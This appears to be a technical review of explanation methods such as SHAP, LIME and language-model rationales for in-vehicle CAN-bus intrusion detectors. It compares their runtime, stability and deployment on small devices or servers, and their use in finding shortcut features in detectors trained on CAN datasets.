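The forest has half as many trees as XGBoost, but they are much larger. A tree of depth 8 has at most 256 leaves, while one of depth 20 can have many thousands. Tolay does not report the number of leaves, but the file sizes roughly indicate the total. The forest's file is 25 times as large, and the square of its maximum depth is 6.25 times as large (400 compared with 64). By this estimate, SHAP should take about 157 times as long for the forest as for XGBoost, which is a third of the measured ratio.

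The single decision tree supports this interpretation. It has the same depth limit as the trees in the forest, and the forest of 150 trees took 124 times as long.

Software accounts for at least some of the rest. According to the documentation of *FastTreeSHAP*, a faster program based on Yang's work, the standard SHAP library explains forests from scikit-learn, the package Tolay used, on a single processor core. For XGBoost models, the library calls XGBoost's own code, which uses all the cores. In tests on an eight-core computer, forests took 13 to 39 times as long to explain as XGBoost models with the same number of trees and depth setting. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) mention no change in this use of cores from version 0.44 to 0.52, the version Tolay used.

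XGBoost switched to a newer algorithm, Quadrature-TreeSHAP, in version 3.3.0, according to its release notes (*3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*). Tolay used version 3.4.0, so the 1.471 seconds were probably not measured with the original TreeSHAP.

The newer algorithm calculates a feature's expected contribution when each of the other features is present with probability p, then averages it over all p from 0 to 1 to get the Shapley value. In the small tree, the interval adds 0.44 when the byte is absent and 0.72 when it is present. Its expected contribution is (1 − p) × 0.44 + p × 0.72, which averages 0.58, the same as before. Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight well-chosen values of p are enough for full numerical precision, however deep the tree is. In their 12 benchmarks, this made the calculation 1.06 to 10.6 times faster on an ordinary processor.

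The forest's 140 ms is plausible for the standard library. Yang reports that explaining 20 million records with a forest of 400 trees of depth 12 took 15 hours on a 100-core server, or about 0.27 core-seconds per record. However, *QuadraSHAP* (2026) ran 15 to 30 times faster than the SHAP library on its own tree benchmarks, and a similar speedup would cut the forest's time to between 5 and 9 ms.

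### What this would mean on a CAN bus

The following figures apply Tolay's times to a CAN bus carrying 2,180 messages per second, about the average on the Hyundai. They are illustrative and were not measured in a vehicle. A CAN detector would have different features and trees, and a vehicle's computer would probably be slower than this laptop.

Explaining every message in one second of traffic would take the laptop about 306 seconds for the random forest and about 0.64 seconds for XGBoost. The laptop could keep up only with XGBoost, and only by explaining messages in batches, because explaining them one at a time would take 7.2 seconds. Batches of 100 would be enough, taking about 0.75 seconds per second of traffic, and each batch would take 46 ms to arrive.

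Nobody would read 2,180 explanations per second, so it makes more sense to explain only alarms. If the detectors raised false alarms as often as they did on Tolay's benign records, normal traffic would produce 5 alarms per second with the forest, 10 with XGBoost and 21 with the decision tree. A spoofing attack on a message that repeats every 10 ms might add 100 forged messages per second, and flooding at the rate given for the Car-Hacking recordings about 3,300. The table shows the computing time per second of traffic:

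| Messages explained | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,180 | 2.5 s | 306 s | 0.64 s |
| False alarms in normal traffic | 0.03 s | 0.62 s | 0.03 s |
| 100 forged messages | 0.13 s | 13 s | 0.33 s |
| 3,300 flooding messages | 3.7 s | 462 s | 0.97 s |

The rows for false alarms and forged messages use the time for a single record, and the other two use the time for batches of 5,000. In normal traffic, SHAP could explain every alarm, even for the forest. During an attack, the forest's explanations would fall behind almost at once, and explaining XGBoost's alarms during flooding would use nearly all of the laptop's capacity.

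On this laptop, SHAP takes 1.3 ms to explain a single alarm from the decision tree and 3.3 ms for one from XGBoost, so both would fit within the 10 ms available for an automatic response. The forest takes 126 ms, which is too slow for an automatic response but would be fast enough for a driver or a remote operator.

### Stability when the verdict stays the same

TreeSHAP uses no random samples, so recomputing an explanation gives the same result. Tolay tested whether explanations also stay the same after small random changes to nine continuous features, such as packet rate and average size, in 50 benign and 50 attack records. The typical change was 1% of the feature's interquartile range, the span of the middle half of its values. Tolay kept a changed record only if the verdict stayed the same and the attack probability moved by at most 0.05.

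One measure was the overlap between the lists of the five most important features before and after the change, meaning the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If one feature changes, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. The average overlap was 0.87 for the decision tree, 0.89 for the random forest and 0.78 for XGBoost. In a typical comparison, the top five stayed the same for the decision tree and the random forest, while one feature changed for XGBoost.

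SHAP needs far less computation for XGBoost than for the forest, but XGBoost's top features are less stable. An operator who sees two nearly identical alarms might therefore see different features listed as the likely causes. The decision tree took less than 1% of the forest's time to explain, yet its top features were almost as stable on this measure. However, it raised four times as many false alarms as the forest.

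Part of the difference may come from the output scale. For XGBoost, TreeSHAP by default explains the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the attack probability to the benign probability. For the other two detectors, it explains the probability itself. A change in probability from 0.95 to 0.999 was small enough to pass Tolay's test, but it raises the log-odds from 2.9 to 6.9. Explaining all three detectors on the same scale would show how much of the difference comes from the scale.

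The sizes of the SHAP values changed more for attacks than for benign records with all three detectors. For the decision tree, the average relative change was 28% for attacks and 5% for benign records. This is inconvenient because attacks most need an explanation. However, an explanation that changes can still be correct, because when an input value crosses one of a tree's cut-offs, the detector follows a different branch, and a faithful explanation has to reflect that.

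### Choosing which records to explain

Selective explanation saves computing time by explaining only some of the detector's decisions. The detector's verdicts stay the same. Tolay compared five policies:

- Explain everything.
- Explain only alarms.
- Explain only uncertain records, with an attack probability between 0.40 and 0.60.
- Explain both alarms and uncertain records.
- Explain all alarms, plus every record classified as benign whose attack probability exceeds a low threshold.

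On test data with equal numbers of benign and attack records, explaining only alarms cut the number of explanations by about 51%, but it covered none of the missed attacks because the detectors had classified them as benign. Explaining only uncertain records cut the number by more than 99.5% but covered almost no attacks. Explaining both alarms and uncertain records also helped little with the missed attacks, because the detectors had classified many of them as benign with high confidence.

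The low threshold covers these confident mistakes. Tolay set it using missed attacks in separate validation data. To cover 95% of them, the threshold goes at the attack probability that only 5% of them fall below. For XGBoost, this was 0.0065, so the policy explains a record even if the detector is 99.3% sure that it is benign. The table shows the share of explanations saved:

| Detector | Balanced data, about 90% of missed attacks covered | Balanced data, about 95% covered | Attack-heavy data, about 90% covered | Attack-heavy data, about 95% covered |
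|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 28% | 15% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Random forest | 31% | 23% | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| XGBoost | 32% | 23% | 3.7% | 2.6% |

"Covered" means only that an explanation exists. At the 95% setting on balanced data, XGBoost's policy would explain about 4,300 missed attacks, but also about 86,000 benign records that were correctly classified as benign. In effect, this adds a second, much more sensitive alarm. An analyst would have to find the attacks among these records, and Tolay did not test whether the explanations help.

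The policy explains nearly all attacks, so it can save time only on benign records. With XGBoost at the 95% setting, it skips about 47% of them. This saves 23% of the explanation time when half of the records are benign, but less than 3% in the attack-heavy data, where 5% are benign.

The choice of detector affects SHAP's runtime much more than the choice of policy. Tolay projects that explaining the whole attack-heavy test set would take about 120 hours with the forest and 15 minutes with XGBoost. The policy would shorten the forest's run by only three hours.

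### Would the savings disappear during flooding?

In normal operation, by contrast, almost all of a car's messages are benign. If XGBoost scored them as it scored Tolay's benign records, the 95% policy would skip 47% of them and still explain about 1,160 messages per second. Explaining only alarms would require about 10 explanations per second. For continuous monitoring, a vehicle could explain alarms immediately and leave the search for missed attacks to a server.

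During a flooding attack, the policy would save less for the same reason as in the attack-heavy data. If 3,300 of 4,000 messages per second came from the attacker, the policy would skip only about 8% of them. The vehicle would also receive nearly twice as many messages as usual, so it would have the most explanations to compute when its computer is busiest.

But flooding messages are often nearly identical. If two messages have the same features, TreeSHAP gives them the same explanation, so a vehicle could compute it once, store it and count the repetitions. Tolay's results don't include this saving because the duplicates had already been removed. In the original data, reusing explanations would have avoided more than half of the work. Reuse would help less if the detector used exact timestamps or intervals, which differ from message to message, or if the attacker varied the data bytes.

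Detectors that evaluate fixed time windows avoid the surge. With the 40 ms windows of the RX-ADS example, the detector makes 50 decisions per second however many messages the attacker sends. At Tolay's single-record times, explaining every window would take 0.17 seconds of computing per second with XGBoost and 6.3 seconds with the forest.

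## Explanations on small computers and off the vehicle

Tolay's timings come from a laptop. A vehicle would have to compute explanations for its alarms on a smaller computer or send the work to a server. Researchers often use the Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer with four processor cores, to test what a small device can do.

### HiFi-XAI on a Raspberry Pi

In *HiFi-XAI*, Awasthi, Vediya and colleagues (2026) ran an explanation method called Conditional Value Attribution Explanation (CVAE) on a Pi 4. Their data come from ordinary computer networks and internet-connected devices, not from vehicles. Like KernelSHAP, CVAE estimates Shapley values, but it aims to replace absent features only with values that fit the features still present. The abbreviation usually stands for conditional variational autoencoder, which HiFi-XAI does not use.

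To explain one record, the method takes these steps:

1. It looks up similar records in the training data.
2. It fits a Gaussian mixture to them, which describes the records as five overlapping bell-shaped clusters and can generate new ones.
3. It puts the features in random order, picks one, and treats those before it as present.
4. It fills in the absent features from the mixture and measures how much the detector's average output changes when the picked feature becomes present.
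5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 and averages the changes.

The paper defines the value of a coalition S as

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

This is the detector's average output when the absent features vary as they do in records that share the present values. The published procedure computes a simpler quantity by drawing complete records from the mixture, regardless of the present features' actual values, and then overwriting those features with their actual values.

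Suppose a flooded 40 ms window has 160 messages at a mean interval of 0.25 ms, and some of its neighbours have 80 messages at 0.50 ms. The procedure can combine 160 messages with an interval of 0.50 ms, which would take 80 ms, twice the length of the window. Using only similar records makes such contradictions smaller but does not prevent them.

Similar records can also hide the reason for an alarm. A flooding message's identifier, 000h, gets a value of zero if all the message's neighbours have the same identifier, as happens with KernelSHAP when every record in the background set has it.

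The procedure also has a scaling error. It divides each feature's total by the number of all draws instead of the number in which it picked that feature. With 71 features, the values are about 71 times too small. This doesn't change their ranking, but they no longer add up to the difference between the detector's output and the baseline.

### What happens when the top features are removed

To compare CVAE with SHAP and LIME, Awasthi and colleagues removed the 10, 20 or 30 highest-ranked features and measured how much recall, the share of attacks detected, fell. Each type of attack counted equally. A larger drop suggests that the ranking found features the detector needs. The table gives the results for 30 features, out of 71 in CIC-IDS-2017 and 46 in CICIoT2023:

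| Dataset | Detector | Ranking | Recall before | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2017 | Random forest | CVAE | 99.3% | 7.4 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | Random forest | SHAP | 96.4% | 0.02 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | XGBoost | CVAE | 98.2% | 4.3 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | Transformer | CVAE | 95.0% | 1.7 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | Small neural network | LIME | 95.4% | 1.7 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | Deep neural network | SHAP | 99.9% | 0.0 |
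| CICIoT2023 | Random forest | CVAE | 95.6% | 62.9 |
| CICIoT2023 | Random forest | SHAP | 97.5% | 1.0 |
| CICIoT2023 | XGBoost | CVAE | 95.6% | 58.6 |
| CICIoT2023 | XGBoost | SHAP | 100.0% | 1.6 |

The SHAP and LIME rows come from detectors that Awasthi and colleagues rebuilt from descriptions in earlier papers, so even rows with the same type of detector come from different trained models, as their different starting recall shows. The researchers also report that, in a separate comparison across five models, CVAE's features always caused the sharpest drop.

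The tiny drops for SHAP are surprising. On CICIoT2023, the random forest lost one percentage point of recall even though it kept only the 16 features that SHAP ranked lowest. This could happen if the researchers retrained the detector and the remaining features carried much the same information as the removed ones, as when Tolay retrained XGBoost without its top feature. If they instead kept the original detector and replaced the removed features with fixed values, unfamiliar inputs could explain part of the large drop for CVAE. The paper does not specify which they did or include a random ranking for comparison.

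The rankings are also averages over many records, so the test cannot show whether CVAE explains a single alarm better than SHAP or LIME does.

### Two minutes for one explanation

Awasthi and colleagues measured the following on the Pi 4:

| | CIC-IDS-2017 | CICIoT2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one explanation | 125 s | 71 s |
| Time to load the files | 9.4 s | 3.3 s |
| Peak memory during the explanation | 16.8 MB | 14.3 MB |
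| Files on disk | 925 MB | 928 MB |

On the Hyundai bus, between 155,000 and 272,000 messages would arrive during one such explanation. That delay would be acceptable for a forensic analyst but not for a driver or remote operator. The researchers acknowledge that they did not achieve sub-second latency and emphasise the low memory use. The 14 to 17 MB figure probably excludes files already loaded, because the search for similar records needs the training sample.

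They also argue that SHAP and LIME need a large background dataset on the device and that their own package is often smaller. But 100 background records with 71 features take up about 28 KB, far less than 925 MB.

A server trained the detector and built the index of similar records. The Pi searched the index, fitted the mixture and computed the attributions, which took over 99% of the time. The paper mentions a fast version in C++ and CUDA, but CUDA requires an Nvidia graphics chip, which the Pi lacks.

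The final stage uses Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, to turn the top features into text. The paper reports no run time for this stage. Two billion parameters at 4 bits each would take up 1 GB, more than all the files on the Pi combined, so the language model probably ran elsewhere.

SHAP can run much faster on the same board. *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (2026) describes a Pi 4 that predicts temperatures in a cold chain and runs SHAP only when the predicted temperature is outside the safe range. Prediction and explanation together took just over 200 ms, mostly because of software overhead. The task is not intrusion detection, but the result shows that the Pi alone does not account for HiFi-XAI's two minutes.

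### A language model next to a CAN detector

*CANalyze-AI* (Bilal, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a much smaller language model to CAN traffic. A random forest and XGBoost flag suspicious windows of 50 frames, and GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, writes a short rationale for each. The system stores each GPT-2 weight in 4 bits to save memory. Detection and explanation together take less than 100 ms per window and fit within 4 GB of memory. The complete system's F1 score was 0.9% higher than that of XGBoost alone.

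An operator would hardly notice a delay of 100 ms, but it is too long for an automatic response. Keeping the delay to 100 ms also limits the length of the text, because language models generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A rationale of 25 tokens leaves at most 4 ms for each.

On the Hyundai's bus, a window of 50 frames arrives in 23 ms. If an attack made the detector flag every window and each explanation took the full 100 ms, GPT-2 could explain fewer than one window in four.

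The system also drafts rules in Sigma, a common format for describing suspicious events in logs. It checks the rules' format before use, but a correctly formatted rule can still match genuine messages.

How much the rationale reveals about the detector depends on GPT-2's input. The paper's abstract mentions no attributions from the decision trees. If the input is only the frames and the verdict, GPT-2 generates its own interpretation of the traffic. For a forged vehicle speed, it might write that the speed jumped from 60 to 140 km/h, even if the trees raised the alarm only because the message rate doubled.

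Researchers could test for this by replacing the trees with a detector that flags the same window for a different reason. If the rationale stays the same, it does not describe the detector. They could also change the feature with the highest SHAP value and check whether the rationale changes.

### Language models that receive SHAP values

Machado and colleagues link their language models directly to the detector through a prompt template that lists the most important features with their SHAP importance. They ask three models (ChatGPT 4o, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) six questions about each attack. The SHAP results summarise many messages, so the answers describe a type of attack rather than a single alarm.

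Even with the same SHAP results, the models disagreed. These were their answers to two questions about fabrication on the CAN bus:

| Model | Does the attacker try to blend in? | In what order does the attack unfold? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | Yes, the forged data closely imitate normal traffic | It keeps the expected message order and timing |
| DeepSeek V3 | Partly, but some values are clearly malicious | Probably safety-critical systems first, then the odometer |
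| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No, the changes are abrupt and easy to detect | The variables do not reveal the order |

The SHAP summary contains no information about sequence, so only Gemini's answer about the order has support. Machado and colleagues regard the differing answers as complementary perspectives. But an investigator would draw different conclusions about the attacker from "closely imitates normal traffic" than from "easy to detect".

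Some of the text also distorts the SHAP results. DeepSeek gives the identifier of the steering angle message as 280, although the plot shows 2B0, so an engineer searching the log for 280 would look at the wrong message. Gemini describes "reduced statistics", apparently because it misread the signal name "SAS_Stat", in which "Stat" almost certainly means status. For fuzzing, DeepSeek highlights lateral acceleration, which ranks 14th of the 20 signals in the plot. Machado and colleagues attribute this to the language model's knowledge of which systems are critical, which may be useful but does not come from the detector.

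The SHAP values make such errors easy to find, because a program could reject any text that names a signal outside the top five or gives a wrong identifier. Machado and colleagues have no automatic check for invented statements and did not measure how closely the text follows the SHAP values. They consider the combined delay too long for real-time safety decisions and recommend using the system to analyze incidents afterward.

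They also suggest comparing generated text with fixed templates. A template such as "The alarm depended most on [signal], which was [value]" takes almost no time to fill in and leaves no room for an invented motive. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) recommends describing behaviour that an administrator recognises, such as a camera contacting unusually many destinations. On a CAN bus, the equivalent might be "message 316h arrived twice as often as usual".

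The text in HiFi-XAI is further from this goal. One of its two published examples describes a "Denial-of-Service (DoS) or reconnaissance scan" without naming a measured feature or deciding which of the two it was. The researchers evaluated 100 texts by their similarity to reference texts they had written themselves. This tests the wording but not whether the text describes the detector.

### Sending the work to a server

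A server can run slower methods and larger language models. The total delay is then

T_total = T_detector + T_transmission + T_remote

where T_transmission covers both directions. Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues (2025), in *Think Fast*, use this sum for a Pi 4 that monitors ordinary network traffic and asks a remote language model about each alarm. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo took 0.84 seconds to answer and the whole process took 1.32 seconds, which leaves 0.48 seconds for the other steps. They set a limit of 1.5 seconds, slow but still acceptable for a remote operator.

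The language model in this system cannot explain why the detector raised the alarm, because its prompt contains neither the traffic features nor any attributions. The prompt contains the Pi's processor load, memory use, latency and energy use, the anomaly score, and a stock description of the detected attack type. In the example, the detector labelled the traffic as a brute-force attack on passwords, and GPT-4 Turbo repeated that label and recommended countermeasures.

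A server that runs SHAP or LIME needs its own copy of the vehicle's detector. The vehicle then uploads the flagged window once, and all the queries run on the server. If the detector existed only in the vehicle, each of LIME's 5,000 queries would have to cross the network. Sent one at a time, with an assumed round trip of 50 ms, they would take more than four minutes.

The upload can be small. An X-CANIDS window contains 16,050 numbers, or 64 KB at 4 bytes each, which takes about 51 ms to send at an assumed 10 Mbit/s. The roughly 1,640 raw messages from the same 0.75 seconds total 26 KB and take about 21 ms to send, but the vehicle would also have to send the signal values stored at the start of the window.

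### CANMentor: a second opinion from the cloud

In *CANMentor*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured several of these terms on CAN data. A small neural network in the vehicle classifies each window of 64 messages. If its confidence is below 90%, the vehicle sends the window to a larger language model in the cloud to be checked. The vehicle also sends a random 0.5% of the other windows, because the small network can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

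To protect the driver's data, the vehicle sends an altered copy of the window. A generator flips 35% or 40% of the bits, depending on the dataset, and tries to preserve the patterns that the classification needs. The average times per window are:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Local detection | 0.6 ms |
| Preparing the altered copy | 2.9–3.6 ms |
| Remote language model | 27–34 ms |
| Total without communication | 31–38 ms |

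The vehicle's steps ran on a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4060, not on an automotive computer. The total time exceeds the 10 ms available for an automatic response even without network delay. With the assumed round trip of 50 ms, it would be 81 to 88 ms.

In CANMentor, if the remote model's reply arrives after a set time limit, the vehicle keeps the local verdict and uses the reply later to train its detector. Liu and colleagues do not give a value for the limit. The remote model was much more accurate on the low-confidence windows, where it was right in 96% to 97% of cases, compared with 55% to 58% for the local detector.

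The remote model returns only a score for each attack type, which does not explain the alarm. Liu and colleagues mention attack explanation as a possible future use. Explaining the remote model's decision would not be enough to explain the vehicle's alarm, because the remote model differs from the vehicle's detector and receives altered data. For example, an attribution to "data byte 3" could refer to bits that the generator had flipped.

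CANMentor's selection rule would also be a poor way to choose which alarms to explain. It mostly picks uncertain windows, and Tolay found that explaining only uncertain records covers almost no attacks.

The rule for late replies is easier to adapt. The vehicle could issue the alarm immediately and add the explanation when it arrives, or save the explanation for an investigator if the operator has already turned to something else. Each request would need to include the alarm's number and the detector's version.

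### When an attacker triggers too many explanations

An explanation usually takes much longer to compute than the detector's decision. An attacker can exploit this by sending easily forged messages that each trigger a long calculation. Jamshidi and colleagues warn of such attacks on their system, where each call to the language model also uses energy.

Suppose a server needs 50 ms per explanation, so it can handle 20 per second, and one attacked car sends 100 alarms per second. The backlog grows by 80 alarms per second. After 10 seconds, a new alarm from any other car in the fleet would wait behind 800 others, which takes 40 seconds. The delay sum therefore needs a fourth term, T_wait.

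Waiting becomes a problem even before the server reaches its capacity. In a standard queueing model, with random arrivals and random computing times, the average time from request to result is

T_wait + T_remote = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of explanations the server can compute per second and λ is the number of requests per second. With μ = 20, the average is 0.1 seconds at 10 requests per second but a full second at 19.

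A rate limit caps the number of explanations per second for each car. At one per second, the attacked car would use only a twentieth of the server's capacity and would hardly delay the other cars' requests. A maximum queue length also limits the wait. If the queue holds at most 20 requests, none waits longer than about a second, and the server rejects any request that arrives when the queue is full.

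Jamshidi and colleagues use a rate limit and call the language model only when the anomaly score exceeds a threshold. The threshold keeps out harmless traffic but does not stop an attacker who raises real alarms on purpose.

With a simple rate limit on explanations, an attacker could flood the bus to use up the limit and then forge a brake message whose alarm gets no explanation. A separate limit for each identifier would help, since thousands of alarms about 000h could then share one explanation while the first alarm about the brake message gets its own. Fuzzing with random identifiers could still trigger many explanations, so the car also needs an overall limit, with some capacity reserved for safety-critical messages.

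If detection and explanation share a processor on the vehicle's own computer, an overload could also delay detection, so the detector needs priority. When the vehicle skips an explanation, it can still save the window for an investigator.

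## What explanations revealed about two CAN detectors

A detector has learned a shortcut when it relies on a pattern that predicts the labels in one dataset but is not what makes the traffic an attack. For example, if every flooding message in the training data has eight data bytes of 0, the detector can recognise flooding by the zeros and ignore the message rate. It would then score perfectly on test data from the same recordings but miss a flood with other data bytes, even though that flood would block the bus just as well.

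A detector with near-perfect scores, such as those on the Car-Hacking recordings, may still rely on such a shortcut. Two student theses from 2026 used explanations to look for shortcuts in newer CAN data, and in a few cases the data made it possible to test what the explanations implied.

### The Chalmers detectors and their data

Tian and Wang (2026), in *Explainable AI for Network Intrusion Detection in Modern In-Vehicle Networks*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, trained a classifier and an autoencoder. Both read the raw fields of a message plus statistics about recent traffic:

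- the number of recent messages and the intervals between them
- the Hamming distance, which is the number of bits that change from one message to the next with the same identifier
- the entropy of the data bytes, which is 0 if all eight are equal and higher the more they vary
- the entropy of the identifiers on the bus

Recurrent networks can work out timing internally, but then there is no timing feature to include in an explanation. Tian and Wang therefore computed the timing statistics in advance and used a plain neural network with three hidden layers.

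They used two datasets. The first, CAN-MIRGU, comes from a car on public roads. Its creators, Rajapaksha, Kalutarage and colleagues, describe a lack of public CAN data with realistic, verified attacks. The second, *can-train-and-test* (2023), has separate test sets for vehicles and attacks that are not in the training data.

On CAN-MIRGU, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.91 for fuzzing and at least 0.98 for flooding, spoofing and replay. The results on can-train-and-test were much worse:

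| Test set | Accuracy | Attacks detected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same vehicle, known attacks | 99.91% | 66% | 0.72 |
| Same vehicle, new attacks | 99.85% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Other vehicle, known attacks | 98.09% | 0% | 0 |
| Other vehicle, new attacks | 99.83% | 0% | 0 |

Accuracy stays above 98% even where the classifier finds no attacks, because almost all messages are normal.

### Sensible timing rules and payload shortcuts

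Tian and Wang explained the classifier with SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, which adds up the detector's gradients along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one. For spoofing and replay on CAN-MIRGU, all three methods gave the highest rank to the number of messages within about 2 ms. This makes sense because injected messages add to otherwise regular traffic.

For flooding, all three ranked the entropy of the data bytes first. The attackers flooded the bus at two very different rates, one message every 1 ms or every 20 ms, but always set every data byte to 255. Low entropy was therefore a more consistent sign of flooding than the message rate.

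The classifier associated fuzzing with low payload entropy, although random data should raise it. The fuzzing messages in CAN-MIRGU have random identifiers but identical data, mostly bytes of 255. An analyst who saw only "payload entropy" at the top of a chart would probably think the classifier had learned a sensible rule.

The explanations could be tested on the other dataset, can-train-and-test, because all flooding messages in its training data contain only zeros, while some in its test data do not. They ranked the number of messages in very short windows first and gave little weight to payload entropy. If that ranking was right, changing the data bytes should make little difference, and on the same vehicle the classifier did catch most of the floods that were not all zeros. Tian and Wang suggest that the message count ranked first because the training data included a wider range of attacks,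 most of which raise the count.

Two spoofing attacks allowed a similar comparison. Both forged the same identifier and placed each forged message directly after a genuine one, but they used different data. The explanations pointed to payload entropy, and the classifier caught the attack whose data were nearly all zeros but missed the one whose data resembled normal messages. This is stronger evidence than a bar chart of features because changing the data under the same injection method changed the verdict as the explanations implied.

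An explanation also showed why the classifier was slow to detect forged engine speeds. It relied on a low Hamming distance, because the forged messages were all identical, but this statistic averages over recent messages and so takes time to fall. In one sequence, it was 11.4, 4.8 and 1.9 for the first three forged messages, which the classifier missed, and 0.8 for the fourth, which it caught. An engineer could fix this with a statistic that reacts faster.

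On the unfamiliar vehicles, both the classifier and the explanations failed. The classifier labelled everything as normal, so there was no change in label for SHAP and LIME to explain. Integrated gradients still ranked the features, but the ranking was the same for every attack in a test set and changed with the random seed.

The rankings also varied between runs. Over four runs on the same messages, SHAP kept about 40% of its top ten features and LIME kept 50% to 60%. SHAP's low figure is unsurprising, because Tian and Wang used only 100 samples, while the library's default is more than 2,000. Integrated gradients gave the same result every time. It also did best on CAN-MIRGU when Tian and Wang removed the top-ranked features, and removing 15 of them reduced the classifier to random guessing.

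### p-values for the autoencoder's alarms

The autoencoder learned from normal CAN-MIRGU traffic. To explain an alarm, Tian and Wang converted each feature's reconstruction error into a p-value:

pᵢ = (number of normal messages with a larger error for feature i) / (number of normal messages)

Suppose the reference data contain 100,000 normal messages, and only 50 of them have a larger error for payload entropy than the flagged message. The p-value is 0.0005, so an error this large is very rare in normal traffic. X-CANIDS also makes signals comparable, but it does so by dividing each error by a threshold. A p-value uses only the rank of the error, so a signal that hardly ever changes, such as the odometer, cannot produce an enormous score.

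For flooding, the average interval between messages on the whole bus was among the five most unusual features in about 95% of messages. Payload entropy was among them in about 73%, so the autoencoder also reacted to the fixed data bytes. Tian and Wang expect the autoencoder to detect fuzzing with random data too, since unusually high entropy is as abnormal as low entropy, but they did not test this.

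They then grouped the attack messages by their p-values, without giving the grouping program the attack names. The grouping worked best with the negative logarithm of the p-value, which spreads out the rare errors. For example, the p-values 0.01 and 0.0001 differ by only 0.0099, but their negative logarithms are 4.6 and 9.2.

In the analysed result, one group contained 72% of the flooding messages and nothing else. Another contained 71% of the fuzzing messages and was 96% pure. A third mixed flooding and fuzzing, and the fourth contained 88% of the spoofing messages and 99% of the replayed ones. The p-values therefore separated flooding from fuzzing fairly well but could not separate spoofing from replay.

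Grouping by p-values or their logarithms matched the attack names better than grouping by the original features. The best scores were 0.43 and 0.34, respectively, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. However, Tian and Wang used the attack names to choose the settings, and an analyst facing unknown attacks would not have those names.

Once the autoencoder has run, computing the p-values takes only 0.6 ms per message on an ordinary processor, or about 0.015 ms on a graphics card that processes 4,096 messages at once. The thesis does not name the hardware.

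### Training the detector to ignore the payload

Once an explanation has exposed a shortcut, an engineer can penalise the detector for using it. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) introduced a method that adds a penalty on the detector's gradients to the usual training loss. In the version that Tian and Wang used, the total loss is

L = L_prediction + λ ‖A ⊙ ∇ₓz(x)‖²

Here z(x) is the detector's score for flooding, and ∇ₓz(x) is the gradient of that score with respect to the features. The mask A is 1 for features the detector should ignore and 0 for the rest, ⊙ multiplies the two feature by feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (One passage in the thesis gives the mask the opposite meaning, but the experiments follow this one, as does *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022).)

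An invented example shows the effect. Let r be 1 if the message rate is high and p be 1 if all data bytes are zero. Two detectors raise the alarm when their score is above 0, and λ is 0.1:

| | Score 2r + 3p − 3 | Score 5r − 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal message | −3 | −3 |
| Flood with zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Flood with other data | −1 | 2 |
| Penalty for using p | 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 | 0 |

If every flood in the training data contains zeros, the two detectors give identical scores in training, so their usual loss is the same. The penalty is lower for the second detector, which also catches floods with other data.

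*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) argues that constraining a model's explanations should change its behaviour if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully. On CAN-MIRGU, Tian and Wang retrained their classifier with a penalty on its gradients for every feature except message counts and intervals. The penalised features in SHAP's top ten for flooding then made up 12% of total importance, down from 21%. But when they measured importance by the gradients, the share stayed at about 53%, which is odd because the penalty acts on the gradients directly. They attribute this to noise in the gradients. They did not test the retrained classifier on floods with other data.

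They ran such a test on can-train-and-test. Before the extra training, the classifier detected none of the 157,652 flooding messages with non-zero data in one recording. Afterwards it detected all of them, and F1 for flooding rose from 0 to 0.61.

The retrained classifier also flagged 21% of the genuine messages in the recording, about 196,000, so more than half of its alarms were false. Some of these messages may have arrived during the flood, when the message rate was high for every message. In normal traffic on a bus as busy as the Hyundai's, a 21% false-alarm rate would produce about 450 false alarms per second. On the original test data for the familiar vehicle, the share of attacks detected fell from 94% to 88%.

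Tian and Wang treat the initial score of 0 as proof of a payload shortcut, but the recording also came from an unfamiliar vehicle. The classifier had missed every known attack on unfamiliar vehicles, whatever the payload, but had caught most floods with non-zero data on the familiar one. The change of vehicle is therefore the more likely cause of the score. The penalty could still have helped, because data bytes differ greatly between vehicles and a detector that ignores them may transfer better.

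The extra training could also have helped without the penalty, since flooding was apparently the only attack it included. Repeating the training with λ set to 0 would show how much of the improvement came from the penalty. Testing a flood of zeros on the unfamiliar vehicle would separate the effect of the payload from that of the vehicle.

A second penalty shortened the explanations by pushing the CAN-MIRGU classifier to rely on few features. It used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all features are equally important and close to 1 when a single feature dominates. For flooding, the coefficient rose from 0.49 to 0.90 without reducing accuracy. Shorter explanations are easier to read, but this penalty does not distinguish good features from bad ones, so it could just as easily make the classifier rely on a shortcut.

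### A convolutional detector for ten CAN buses

In a Leiden University bachelor's thesis, *Building Trust in Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems Through XAI Methods* (August 2026), Fu examined a detector trained on the CarDS recordings. These recordings contain about 397 million CAN messages from a 2020 electric car with ten CAN buses (Hellemans, Hamborg and colleagues, 2026, *CarDS*). Some messages use CAN FD, a newer format with up to 64 data bytes.

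Each input is a window of 64 messages with 82 features per message. The features include the identifier, the data bytes, the bus that carried the message, and the time since the last message with the same identifier on the same bus. The detector is a dilated convolutional network, which slides small filters along the sequence. A filter in the first layer combines three neighbouring messages. The filters in the next two layers skip positions, so their outputs cover 7 and then 15 messages without extra weights.

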